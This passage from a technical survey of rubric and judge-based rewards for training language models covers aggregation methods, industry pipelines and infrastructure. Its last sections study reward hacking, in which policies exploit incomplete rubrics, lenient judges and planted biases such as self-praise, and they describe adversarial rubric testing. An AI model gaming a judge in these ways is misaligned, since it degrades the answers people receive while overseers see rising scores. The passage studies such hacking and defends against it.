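RewardAnything scored low partly because of a stricter rule for models that compare answers, which counted them as right only if they picked the better answer in both orders. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. The *RLBFF* models avoid this position bias by judging each answer alone.

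The results on JudgeBench depend on which principle the team chose for each subject. For the reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", an odd standard for logic puzzles. The model scored 74.5% on those questions with that principle and 69.4% with "accuracy of information". The paper says the principle should be the one that best describes the category, but it seems more likely that the team tried several wordings and kept the one that scored highest. If so, some of the advantage over the standard model comes from tuning on the test, and the reasoning result is little evidence of whether the model follows principles.

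### Training a policy on reused feedback

For the alignment run, the team trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on the same prompts, sampling four answers per prompt. The slower reward model scored each answer against the principle supplied with the prompt, but the policy's input did not include the principle. The comparison run used the standard reward model.

| Policy | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MT-Bench |
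|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44.0 | 67.6 | 9.38 |
| Trained with the standard reward model | 47.5 | 67.4 | 9.45 |
| Trained with RLBFF | 55.6 | 70.3 | 9.50 |

The gain on Arena-Hard is large, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. It is good evidence that comments collected for another purpose can improve a strong policy without new labelling. But the two reward models differ in their base models as well as in the principle, and only one reasons at length before giving a score. The team also trained a policy with the faster principle-following model, but started from Llama 3.3, so that run doesn't separate the effects either. Training Qwen3-32B with the faster model would have shown how much the principles contribute without the reasoning. It would also have been useful to developers for whom ten seconds per rollout is too slow, since the policy run already took about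 6,900 GPU-hours.

### When one criterion drowns out another

*RLBFF* avoids combining scores by using one principle per prompt. With a full rubric, the simplest method is to add the scores, but a criterion whose scores vary widely can then dominate the total. Suppose criterion A is a yes-or-no check on whether a medical answer gives the right dose, and criterion B is a mark out of 10 for the explanation. The table shows the GRPO advantages of four answers under three ways of combining the scores.

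| Answer | A | B | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add | Count B only if A is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | −0.96 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | −0.96 | −1.78 | −0.86 |
| Third | 1 | 9 | 1.35 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| Fourth | 0 | 8 | 0.58 | −0.22 | −0.86 |

The plain totals are 4, 4, 10 and 8. After normalisation the fourth answer has an advantage of 0.58, so training makes it more likely even though the dose is wrong. The first two answers tie, although only one has the right dose. This happens because scores on B vary much more than scores on A (standard deviations of 2.55 and 0.5). *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn musical scores into programs, also warns that high-variance rewards can cause this problem even when every component has a reasonable weight.

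GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in January 2026, avoids this by applying GRPO's formula to each criterion separately and then adding the results:

A(i) = w₁·A₁(i) + … + w_n·A_n(i),

where A₁(i) is answer i's advantage on the first criterion alone and w₁ is that criterion's weight.

The fourth answer gets 0.78 for its explanation and −1 for its dose, a total of −0.22. GDPO then normalises the totals over the whole batch, so adding more criteria doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some of the team's runs failed to converge.

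A simpler remedy is to put the criteria on the same scale. Dividing B by 10 before adding would give the fourth answer −0.53. The problem is already much smaller when every criterion is a yes-or-no check, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Separate normalisation also penalises rare failures heavily, as it did in Sparrow's reward. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, if half of a group of 16 answers fail an essential criterion, each failure subtracts 1.0 from that answer's combined score. If only one of the 16 fails an optional criterion, its normalised score on that criterion is −3.87. Multiplied by the weight of 0.3, this subtracts 1.16, more than failing the essential criterion does.

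Separate normalisation does not recover every lost distinction either. Liu and colleagues mention three answers scored by two yes-or-no rewards, where two answers earn a point from the first reward only and the third earns a point from the second only. They say GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. Each reward taken alone does produce non-zero advantages, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when the rewards have equal weights. This is reasonable, since equal weights mean that the developer has no preference between the two points.

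### How much separate normalisation helped

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1, much like the example above. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format, presumably because the correctness score outweighed the format score when the raw scores were added together.

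On mathematics, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to at most 4,000 tokens. It scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. The 6.3-point lead mentioned earlier therefore doesn't show that GDPO made the model better at competition problems, only that it prevented most of the loss that came with shorter answers. With GDPO, the share of answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5%.

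Ordinary code computed all of these rewards, so the experiments don't show how GDPO handles a judge's errors. *APE* (2026), on improving prompts for image generators, does use GDPO with a judge, a vision-language model that scores several test points per image.

### Required criteria as gates

Even when every criterion is on the same scale, a sum lets an answer make up for a serious failure with several minor successes. In the acidosis rubric, the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets all the other criteria scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. An answer with the right dose that leaves out the calculation steps, the patient's data and the optional point scores 3.6/5.3 = 0.68, so the answer with the wrong dose would get the higher reward in training.

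A gate prevents this by giving no credit for other criteria until the answer meets the required one. In the last column of the earlier table, B counts only if A is met, so both answers with the wrong dose score zero. Training penalizes them equally, although the fourth answer has a much better explanation. If every answer in a group fails the required criterion, the model learns nothing from that group, which could happen often early in training.

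Liu and colleagues found that gating the length reward, so that only correct answers received it, was more effective than lowering its weight. Keeping answers short is easier than solving problems, and their policies learned it within about 100 steps, at first at the expense of correctness. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the result. The table shows results on AIME for a seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.4% before training.

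| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GDPO accuracy | GRPO answers over limit | GDPO answers over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if the answer is correct | 53.3% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy, but more answers exceeded the length limit, as expected when correctness comes first. With the gate in place, changing the weight on length had a predictable effect. A gate can therefore set which aim comes first while a weight adjusts how much the others count.

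### Changing the weights during training

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by another weakness of fixed weights. A policy soon learns easy criteria such as fluency, but small differences on them can still decide which answer wins. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for first-person role play, but a fixed weighting put a fluent, detailed answer near the top even though it wasn't in the first person.

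Their method estimates how much room for improvement each criterion has left. A judge compares the eight answers in a group with one another and scores them from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The code first ranks the answers with the original weights. It then computes P_k, the average score on criterion k as a fraction of the maximum, counting the higher-ranked answers more heavily. The new weight is

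w_k(new) ∝ w_k · (1 − P_k + ε)²,

where ε is a small constant, and the code rescales the weights so that their total stays the same. Finally it ranks the answers again with the new weights, reusing the judge's scores.

Suppose fluency and role play both start with a weight of 1, and the best answers average 9 out of 10 on fluency and 5 on role play. The gaps to a perfect score are 0.1 and 0.5 of the scale, which square to 0.01 and 0.25. Rescaled to sum to 2, the new weights are about 0.08 for fluency and 1.92 for role play. An answer that leads another by 3 points on fluency but trails by 2 on role play would win by 1 point under equal weights, but loses by about 3.6 under the new ones.

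Huang and colleagues compared this with four fixed methods on three Qwen models, using GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. The table shows the average over six benchmarks covering chat, writing, emotional intelligence, science and medicine.

| How the criteria were combined | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Hard rules as a gate | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
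| Lowest criterion score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The two versions of Focal Reward beat every fixed method in 35 of 36 comparisons. With Focal Reward, the smallest model reached the threshold on 47.4% of the chat criteria it had started weak on, compared with 39.2% with fixed weights. Its answers were also shorter, at 1,083 tokens instead of 1,351, which cut the time per training step from 282 seconds to 175. The extra calculation takes 36 milliseconds.

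Updating the weights throughout training seems essential. Computing the new weights once and then freezing them gave an average of 46.0 over four benchmarks, no better than the 46.1 for equal weights, while continual updates gave 48.6. Continual updating suits GRPO and similar algorithms better than PPO, whose value model would have to adapt to the changing weights.

The gate did worse than equal weights here, but it helped Liu and colleagues, whose gate relied on an exact check of a mathematical answer. Hard rules for open-ended prompts depend on a judge, and a single mistaken "no" cancels the credit for everything else the answer did well. Taking the lowest criterion score has the same weakness. Gates probably help mainly where the required criterion is easy to check reliably.

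### One overall judgement with the rubric in view

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by having the judge combine the criteria itself and give each answer a single rating. This takes one call per answer, needs no numerical weights, and lets the judge treat a wrong dose as decisive without a special rule. They found the weighted average easier to interpret but more brittle. With a single rating, though, nobody knows how the judge weighs the criteria, and the judges in RubricBench sometimes overrode essential requirements. Whole-number ratings also bring back the problem of ties.

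A rubric seems to help most when the judge is weak. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric improved the accuracy of judges of every size they tested, with the largest gains for the smallest. Policies trained with these judges scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judges had rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 when they didn't. A developer may therefore be able to save money by pairing a good rubric with a cheaper judge.

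*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses an overall judgement to train image generators. The policy makes two images, and a vision-language model with a rubric in its prompt picks the better one. The winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. Fixed rewards avoid questions about how to scale scores, but they treat a narrow win the same as a clear one. Training raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, from 0.66 to 0.80.

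Developers can also use different methods for different prompts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

If the training code saves a separate score for each criterion, a developer can try other ways of combining them without calling the judge again. For example, they can recompute the advantages for a few hundred groups of answers with a sum, a gate or separate normalisation, and read the answers whose advantage changes sign. With a single rating, trying a different balance between the criteria means judging every answer again.

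## 2025 and 2026: what developers report from full-scale training

The rubric experiments mostly used policies of seven or eight billion parameters and one or two kinds of prompt. A company that trains a general assistant also needs it to solve mathematics problems, write programs and use tools. Ordinary code can check much of that work exactly. Several developers explain in their technical reports how they divide prompts between such checks and a model that judges answers. The table compares Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), MiniMax's *MiniMax-M1* (2025), Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

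| Model | Automatic checks | Judge | Standard reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Rules for reasoning, format and some instructions | A 72-billion-parameter model scores answers against a reference answer | Kept for prompts with no reference answer |
| MiniMax-M1 | Rules for explicit constraints | A generative reward model compares answers with a reference answer | None described |
| Kimi K2.5 | Results of reasoning, agentic and image tasks | Generative reward models apply internal criteria to general requests and to agents' work | None described |
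| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tests for code, programs for format and some instructions | A generative reward model compares two answers, under written principles if there are any | Replaced by the judge |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases for easily checked tasks | The policy itself, guided by rubrics | Dropped |

All five developers use automatic checks where they can. Qwen's team argues that well-designed rules are precise and prevent reward hacking. But rules can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, so the team had a language model score answers against a reference. MiniMax had the same problem with its 25,000 general training examples and used its generative reward model to check answers.

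For open-ended prompts, MiniMax's judge compares each rollout with a reference answer, so the reference sets the standard. MiniMax chose references with a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs answers with similar win-loss records in each round. With 16 candidates, four rounds would take 32 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

Only Qwen3, the oldest of the five (May 2025), still had a standard reward model, trained on human preferences. But five reports are a small sample, and companies that publish nothing about their reward models may do something else.

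### NVIDIA's judge starts taking principles

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are the clearest case of a principle-conditioned reward model being added to an existing pipeline. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a generative reward model without principles. NVIDIA trained this reward model from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, using GRPO on human comparisons and synthetic safety data. The company chose it over a Bradley–Terry model because other studies had found that generative reward models generalise better, which reduces the risk of reward hacking.

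For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA started from the same model and reused much of the data, but trained the judge to follow principles, with the stated aim of guiding the policy on topics such as safety and its own identity. NVIDIA also used the judge for more of the training, both throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and in a separate RLHF stage at the end. The main stage mixed 21 environments (types of task with their own scoring), including one for complex instructions that scored answers with a rubric fixed in advance.

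Each batch in the main stage had 256 prompts with 16 answers each. With GRPO, the proof checker and the judge could score different prompts in the same batch without sharing a scale. NVIDIA found that training on all the environments together gave stable gains, while training on just one caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. This supports mixing the tasks but doesn't show what the principles added.

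NVIDIA then noticed that larger policies were increasingly exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller or less capable than the policy. It therefore built the judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra from the version of Ultra that had finished supervised fine-tuning. The judge scores each of two answers and gives a third score for their ranking. When there are several principles, it gives these three scores for each principle and then overall, but only the overall scores are used in the reward.

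In this format the judge balances the principles itself, but its output still includes a separate verdict on each. A developer could save these verdicts and later try combining them with a sum or a gate.

NVIDIA ran RLHF for Ultra in several rounds. After each one, it tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected data to address them. The company says the principle-following judge made this much more flexible, because the judge could apply different principles in the next round without retraining. Sun and colleagues had done something similar in 2023 when they added prohibitions to SALMON's reward model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*'s account of these rounds doesn't include scores from before and after a change of principle, so it's hard to tell how much such changes improved the policy.

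*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that NVIDIA later used Ultra's judge to train a smaller model. Reusing a judge avoids having to train a new one, but Razin and colleagues showed that the best reward model for one policy may work poorly for another.

### Using the policy as its own judge

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage for a trillion-parameter model. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), which consists of notes on that report, Moonshot used pass-or-fail checks for mathematics, code and logic puzzles. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own answers using internal rubrics. According to a summary of *Kimi K2*, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on public and in-house preference data to teach it to judge.

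In DeepSeek-V4, the policy is also the generative reward model. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the model both to judge and to answer, with rubric-guided data for tasks that code can't easily check. The company reports "highly robust scoring" and says it needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. In describing the method, DeepSeek doesn't compare it with a separate judge or a scalar reward model.

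NVIDIA's experience suggests that a fixed judge can fall behind an improving policy. When the policy judges its own responses, the judge benefits from the same training, and there is no second large model to hold in memory. But the judge also shares the policy's mistakes. If the policy has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may give that advice and then mark it as correct. A rubric prevents this only if it states the right answer or at least names the risk.

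The scores can also drift because the judge changes with every update. If an update comes when only half the answers in a group have scores, the judge may score the other half more strictly, which distorts the advantages just as splitting a group between two listwise calls does.

Shopee, an online retailer, took the opposite approach for its CompassMax-V3-Thinking model. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter judge that the team trained first and then froze. Where a reference answer exists, a rollout gets 1 if the judge rates it at least as good as the reference and 0 if not. The standard stays the same throughout training, but as with anchors, a policy that improves enough will meet it every time.

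### Adding a judge to an automatic check

Most of these pipelines route each prompt to either an automatic check or a model's judgement. Moonshot combined the two for Kimi K2.5, applying generative reward models on top of automatic checks for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artefacts. A test can confirm that a program runs, but not that an explanation has the right amount of detail or that a page looks good. The team used several alternative rubrics for different contexts, partly to keep the policy from overfitting to one set of preferences.

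The scale of the judge's scores matters here. Kimi K2.5's training algorithm subtracts the mean of the group's rewards but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it charges a penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the answers:

objective for a token = ratio × ( r(i) − mean of the group's rewards ) − τ × (log ratio)²,

where the ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, and τ sets the size of the penalty. (The code ignores the first term when the ratio leaves a set range.) As with β in PPO, a larger reward scale weakens the penalty, so a developer who copies this set-up has to choose the judge's units with care.

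Moonshot reports a comparison for another part of the reward, a length budget, but its section on rubrics has none. In alternating phases of training, an answer over the budget earned nothing if the policy already solved that problem often enough. In tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, this shortened the output by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance.

A training recipe from the data vendor Surge AI, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), gives an exact formula for tool use. The reward is normally the share of required criteria that the answer meets, less a deduction for prohibited content. If the agent makes a prohibited change to its environment or causes a side effect that nobody asked for, the reward becomes

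R = 0.25 × c − 0.25,

where c is the share of criteria met. An attempt to reach the environment's backend or to inject instructions gets −0.25 whatever else the agent did.

An agent that meets 80% of the criteria but causes a side effect gets a reward of −0.05, less than the 0.1 for one that meets only 10% and causes none. This works like a gate, except that agents that cause side effects still get different rewards depending on how much of the job they did. The policy can therefore learn from a group in which every agent causes a side effect, whereas an ordinary gate would give them all zero.

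Surge's runs also don't divide by the standard deviation. The formula multiplies c by 0.25 for attempts with side effects, so differences among these attempts have a quarter of the usual influence. Dividing would cancel that reduction in a group made up entirely of such attempts, producing updates as large as those from a group of clean ones.

### When the judge trains only a teacher

NVIDIA and DeepSeek have both changed the stage of training that comes after the judge is used. Each trains several specialist models with reinforcement learning, then trains the final model to imitate them. The final model (the student) writes its own answers, and the specialist for that kind of prompt (the teacher) assigns a probability to every token. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. For example, if the teacher gives a token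 a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage in Ultra's version is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69.

In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the principle-following judge trains the "chat teacher". DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers, and this distillation entirely replaced the earlier stage in which DeepSeek mixed different rewards. Its loss is

w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂) + … ,

where π is the student, π₁ and π₂ are teachers and each w is the weight of one teacher.

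Every teacher contributes a difference in log-probabilities, even if one was trained on unit-test rewards of 0 or 1 and another on a judge's scores out of 10. Developers therefore don't have to make the two rewards comparable within one training run. They still have to decide how much weight to give each teacher, and a badly scaled reward can still produce a poor teacher.

Judging also takes less compute, since the last stage doesn't call the judge. Ultra's distillation used 1,024 prompts per batch with a single answer to each, and NVIDIA found no benefit from sampling more. Teachers from very different training pipelines didn't combine well, so NVIDIA first fine-tuned the student briefly on data like the teacher's.

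### How much the judge contributes

The developers' accounts of their judges are good evidence that a generative reward model with written criteria can work in full-scale training, but they only weakly support the claim that it caused the final model's results. The natural way to test that claim is to train a second full-size model with the same prompts and a different judge, which is expensive, and the accounts don't include such a run. Comparing benchmark scores across the reports doesn't help, because the models also differ in size, data and much else.

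Surge makes a similar point about training data. Most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets, so their results show the effect of the mixture but not of any single dataset. Surge trained on five datasets separately, each with a new set of small add-on weights. A developer could compare judges the same way, by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the judge.

Some reports, such as *Nemotron 3 Nano*, offer the judge's own benchmark scores as evidence, showing steady improvement on RM-Bench and JudgeBench during training. But *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on a third benchmark. The team then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the RRM-32B-trained policy's average score across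 general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly found, using judges and policies of four billion parameters, that the most accurate judge wasn't necessarily the best one to train with. It also compared judges that reason before answering with judges that only answer, and rated the resulting policies on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Among policies from trained judges, the best reached 961 with a judge that only answered and 803 with one that reasoned first. If the ratings work as intended, the first policy would win about 71% of comparisons with the second.

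This is encouraging for developers who can't accommodate long judgements, but the result may not hold for larger models. Without special training, the reasoning judge did better. Late in training, the score of the policy using the trained reasoning judge also fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 of a policy using an off-the-shelf version. Similar comparisons need tests at several points in training, since comparing only the final checkpoints would have favoured the off-the-shelf judge.

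### Serving a judge during training

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge needs the same kind of serving software as the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a demanding setup in which Qwen3-235B reasons about every pair of answers to a prompt. With Nemotron 3 Nano's batch of 128 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, comparing every pair would take 15,360 judgements per training step. If each judgement averages 1,000 tokens, the judge generates about 15 million tokens per step, the same as a policy whose answers average 7,500 tokens.

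This load is manageable only if many judgements run at once. At ten seconds each, slightly faster than the reasoning model in *RLBFF*, 15,360 judgements would take 43 hours one after another. They would take five minutes if the hardware could run 512 at a time without slowing down. Shorter judgements also help, and NVIDIA trained Ultra's judge with a penalty on reasoning to save tokens.

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA put training and generation on separate accelerators. This avoids repeatedly moving two large programs in and out of the same memory, but leaves some hardware idle when one side has to wait. The company ran the training loop with its own NeMo RL and connected it to the environments with NeMo Gym. In NeMo Gym, an agent server performs the task, a model server generates text through an engine such as vLLM, and a resource server returns the reward. The training loop receives the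 reward in the same way whether it comes from a unit test or a judge, so it is easier to replace one with the other.

NVIDIA used Ray, a system for distributing work over many machines, to schedule the judge models on the same cluster as the training and generation processes. At about 1,000 accelerators, runs often failed because two processes tried to use the same network port. One process would check that a port was free, and another would take it before the first could connect. Judge servers also need ports, so a set-up that works in a small trial may fail this way at full size.

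Smaller teams can avoid some of this by doing part of the work beforehand. In *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a rubric of three to five weighted criteria for each prompt after seeing seven existing answers ranked by quality. The team checked the rubrics' format and then kept them fixed. Training ran on one machine with eight accelerators and used vLLM to generate answers.

Long runs limit what a judge can compare. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains agents with a context of 64,000 tokens, using the slime framework for training and SGLang for text generation. The judge, Qwen3-235B, has a context of about 131,000 tokens, which fits one complete run, a rubric and a judgement. Two complete runs would leave almost no room for the rubric and judgement. A developer who wants to compare long runs would have to show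 the judge only the final reports or score each run separately.

### Scoring answers as they finish

Some answers take much longer to generate than others, and accelerators sit idle if training waits for the slowest. In Nemotron 3 Super, generation therefore continues while the policy trains. Finished answers go into a buffer, and the training engine takes a batch when enough have arrived. The generation servers receive new weights without waiting for unfinished answers, so a single answer may contain tokens from different versions of the policy. NVIDIA keeps the servers at most one training step behind and ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between versions. The company used a similar method, also built on NeMo RL, in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) to train a model to write mathematical proofs.

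The scoring method affects how much judging can happen before a whole group of answers is ready. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers in a group are ready and the last takes another ten minutes. In the meantime, a pointwise judge can score the 15 answers and a pairwise judge can finish 105 of its 120 comparisons, but a listwise judge can't start because it needs the whole group in one call. Listwise scoring uses the fewest calls, but it may delay training the most when answer lengths vary widely.

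A time limit prevents long waits but changes the training data. In some of Surge's runs, the code dropped groups that finished too late, while in others it paused new groups until a late one had caught up. Dropping late groups keeps the hardware busy but probably removes more of the long and difficult tasks, while waiting keeps those tasks but wastes some time.

DeepSeek points out that restarting interrupted answers from scratch makes short answers too common, because they are more likely to finish before a computer fails or another job interrupts them. Suppose the policy writes answers of 1,000 and 20,000 tokens equally often, and each 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk of interruption. Short answers finish without interruption 99% of the time and long ones 82%, so after restarts about 55% of the finished answers will be short. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving every token as the model writes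 it and continuing from the same place.

The same bias can affect a judge that reasons. If a judgement times out and the code starts a new one, the retry is more likely to finish in time when the judge happens to reason briefly. This matters if brief judgements tend to favour different answers, perhaps because the judge misses errors that take longer to find. Resuming the interrupted judgement avoids the problem. If the software can't do that, a developer can rerun some of the timed-out judgements with a much longer limit and check whether the verdicts change.

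## 2026: policies that exploit written criteria, and the repairs tried

In 2026 several teams trained policies on rubric scores and also graded them with a second measure not used in training. In many of these runs, the rubric score kept rising after the second measure had stalled or begun to fall. This can happen in three main ways, which need different repairs: the criteria may leave out something that matters, the judge may misapply a sound criterion, or the policy may learn wording that sways the judge.

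### Criteria that leave something out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. Three frontier models from different companies then judged the trained policy's answers against the original model's. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when shown the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. Since the judges were the same both times, the reversal must come mostly from the rubrics' criteria.

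On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. (The judges without rubrics did have instructions that named conciseness and stressed false claims, so the 78.4% partly reflects those.)

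### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of a similar reversal to how the code adds up the criteria. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with a weighted sum as the reward. On HealthBench, coverage of detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate physician-written criteria, never used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

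The team could predict the problem before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can run this test on any rubric in an afternoon.

They then changed how the criteria were combined. In one version, an answer earned credit for a group of criteria only if it met all of them. The team's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

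| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating, original wording | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length wasn't the main cause. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. One overall rating did as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single rating worked best. But no version came close to the original score of 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, and answers under it were about three times as long as the original model's. Summing therefore explains part of the damage, and omissions probably explain much of the rest.

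### A judge that gives credit too easily

To isolate judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubrics the same and changed only the judge used in training. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and measured

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, which another model graded, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

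The two judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal shares. They credited answers that met only part of a compound criterion, counted something as stated when it was only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the precise claim. The proportions were similar for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first kind, but in a weighted sum it also creates more easy points for the policy to collect.

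The reference judges aren't clearly better than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Measured against medical experts' labels, it had an F1 score of 80.2, while the three reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so some of the credits they rejected in runs trained with it may have been correct. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3, so the evidence against it is stronger.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. On difficult HealthBench prompts, the held-out score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the held-out score fell about 22 points from its peak.

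Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for a whole GRPO group. SALMON also drew its principles at random, though for variety. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average held-out score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores hardly differed, at 67.5% and 69.8% in science. So dropout mostly slows the decline, and a developer who stops training at the right time gets most of the benefit without dropout.

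### Wording that sways the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias on purpose:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The code logs the two parts separately, so the rubric score serves as the independent measure.

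Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after ordinary rubric training, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Once the policy began exploiting the bonus, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. On these medical prompts, exploitation began at about step 68 for a bonus on blessing phrases, step 91 for one on particular words, and step 460 for the one on self-praise. It began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary training was reinforcing that feature anyway. No hacking emerged in two of the eight settings.

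These experiments show how a policy exploits a bias in its judge, but not how often real judges have biases this large. They also show that a run can look healthy for hundreds of steps before it goes wrong.

### RubricArmor: attacking the criteria before training

RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced in October, looks for weaknesses in a rubric before any policy trains on it:

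1. A language model drafts a rubric from the prompt.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a deliberate defect.
3. If the judge gives that answer full marks, a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves the changes.

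The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision. In one example, the flawed answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, and the repaired one also checks the location.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, using the same judge throughout. With rubrics written directly from the prompt, the judge picked the better answer 70.1% of the time. Accuracy was 74.0% with ChasingTail, the best earlier method in the comparison, and 77.1% with RubricArmor. RubricArmor seems to need written answers with deliberate defects, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects.

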